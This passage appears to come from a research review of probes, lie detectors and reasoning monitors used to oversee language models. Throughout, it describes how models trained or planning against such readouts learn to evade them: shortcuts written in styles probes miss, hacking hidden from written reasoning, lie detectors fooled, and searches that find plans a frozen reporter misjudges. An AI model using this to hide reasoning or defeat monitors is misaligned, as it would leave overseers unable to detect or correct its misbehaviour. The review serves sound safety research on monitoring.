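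The results show that a probe trained on cases people understand can generalise in the wrong direction. But the researchers wrote the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well these methods would catch an AI's own schemes.

### How far newer readouts carry over

Later work has moved towards models that hide information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. They recovered the word by examining the network's internal calculations, but this wasn't necessary, because methods that used only the model's outputs also recovered it.

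In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a lie detector responded strongly to whether a statement was true, even on text unlike its training data. However, it also relied somewhat on superficial cues, and the researchers could mislead it with a response they wrote by hand. They based this analysis on a single example and describe it as subjective.

Other methods produce sentences instead of scores. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes several that train a separate model to put activations into words. Its own method trains a second personality inside the same model, which can draw on the model's internal states when it reports on them. Such a system is much closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. It also has the same problem, because it must be trained on examples of honest reports, and people can check those examples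 only when they know the truth.

There is good evidence that networks often represent facts their outputs contradict, and that simple probes can often find those facts. The evidence is much weaker for cases that no person could have labelled, because researchers need the right answers to score a probe. They have to use questions that people can answer and treat them as if people couldn't.

### Training against a readout

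If developers use a working probe in training, penalising the model whenever the probe detects a lie or a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the probe doesn't detect.

Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task succeeds 40% of the time, and success earns a reward of 1, so honesty earns 0.4 on average. A shortcut always passes the tests. It earns 1 if the probe misses it and −1 if the probe catches it. If the probe catches a fraction c of shortcuts, they earn an average of

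(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−1) = 1 − 2c

With c at 90%, this is −0.8, and training discourages shortcuts. But the model may occasionally write one in an unusual style that the probe catches only 20% of the time. That version earns 0.6, more than honesty does, so training strengthens it. In this example, training favours any style of shortcut that the probe catches less than 30% of the time. A probe with a high average detection rate can therefore fail if the model ever happens to use a style that the probe usually misses.

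*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a case of this. Its simplest probes averaged the activations over a whole response or used only those at the end. As the model's responses grew longer during training, these probes became easy to evade. The researchers switched to a probe that gives more weight to the revealing parts of a response, and it kept working on long responses. This fixed the weakness they had found, but the new probe may have others.

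A model under training could also learn to produce the same text with different activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a system that prevents this while training a model to write tasks for other models. A probe scores each valid task, and the score becomes the reward. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model as the copy processes the finished task. Since training never changes the copy, the model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations.

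Freezing the copy has the same limit as judging the future by the function an AI has now. The rule is protected from change, but the model still chooses its input and can write text that the frozen copy misreads. Freezing also works only when the text contains the relevant facts. A frozen copy reading a polished but dishonest report may not detect that the model that wrote it took a shortcut. That model's own activations might have shown the shortcut, but training can change them.

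*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports that when models are trained with a lie detector, some become honest and others learn to evade it.

### Pressure on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer, so people can read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini during programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and it worked even when the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than o3-mini.

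In October 2026 Google disclosed a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). The reasoning was visible to the training process, so training could directly change what the model wrote there. By the end of the run, words associated with hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

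Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, but anyone relying on its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning it, although the evidence comes from one small run.

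Google now avoids using its monitors' verdicts in training, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This keeps the model's reasoning informative for longer but doesn't guarantee that it is honest. thezvi also reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

### Planning against a readout

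A company can keep a monitor out of training and use it only to raise alarms, but if V refers to a readout, that readout helps determine what the AI aims at. The AI will then look for plans that make the readout favourable, even if nobody trains the network again.

Suppose the predictor and reporter in the vault example are both frozen. A plan scores 10 if the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, minus a penalty that depends on the plan. Guarding the diamond has a penalty of 4, so it scores 6. Letting the diamond go and leaving a copy has a penalty of 1, so it scores 9 if the reporter wrongly answers that the diamond is safe. The reporter makes this mistake for only one in 10,000 of the plans that leave a copy.

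If the search considers 1,000 plans and a tenth of them leave a copy, there is about a 1% chance that any of those 100 fools the reporter, so the AI will almost certainly guard the diamond. If it considers a million plans, about ten of the 100,000 that leave a copy will fool the reporter, and the AI will pick one of those ten. The reporter is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search finds plans that it judges wrongly.

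Designers could also reject any plan that produces unusual activity in the network. Mallen and colleagues built a detector like this without using any examples of untruthful behaviour, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an impressive AUROC of 0.95. But it still ranks one pair in twenty the wrong way round, and a search through a million plans would find many that it fails to flag. A strict enough threshold would stop most of them, but it would probably also reject good plans that no person would have thought of, which are a large part of the reason for using a powerful AI.
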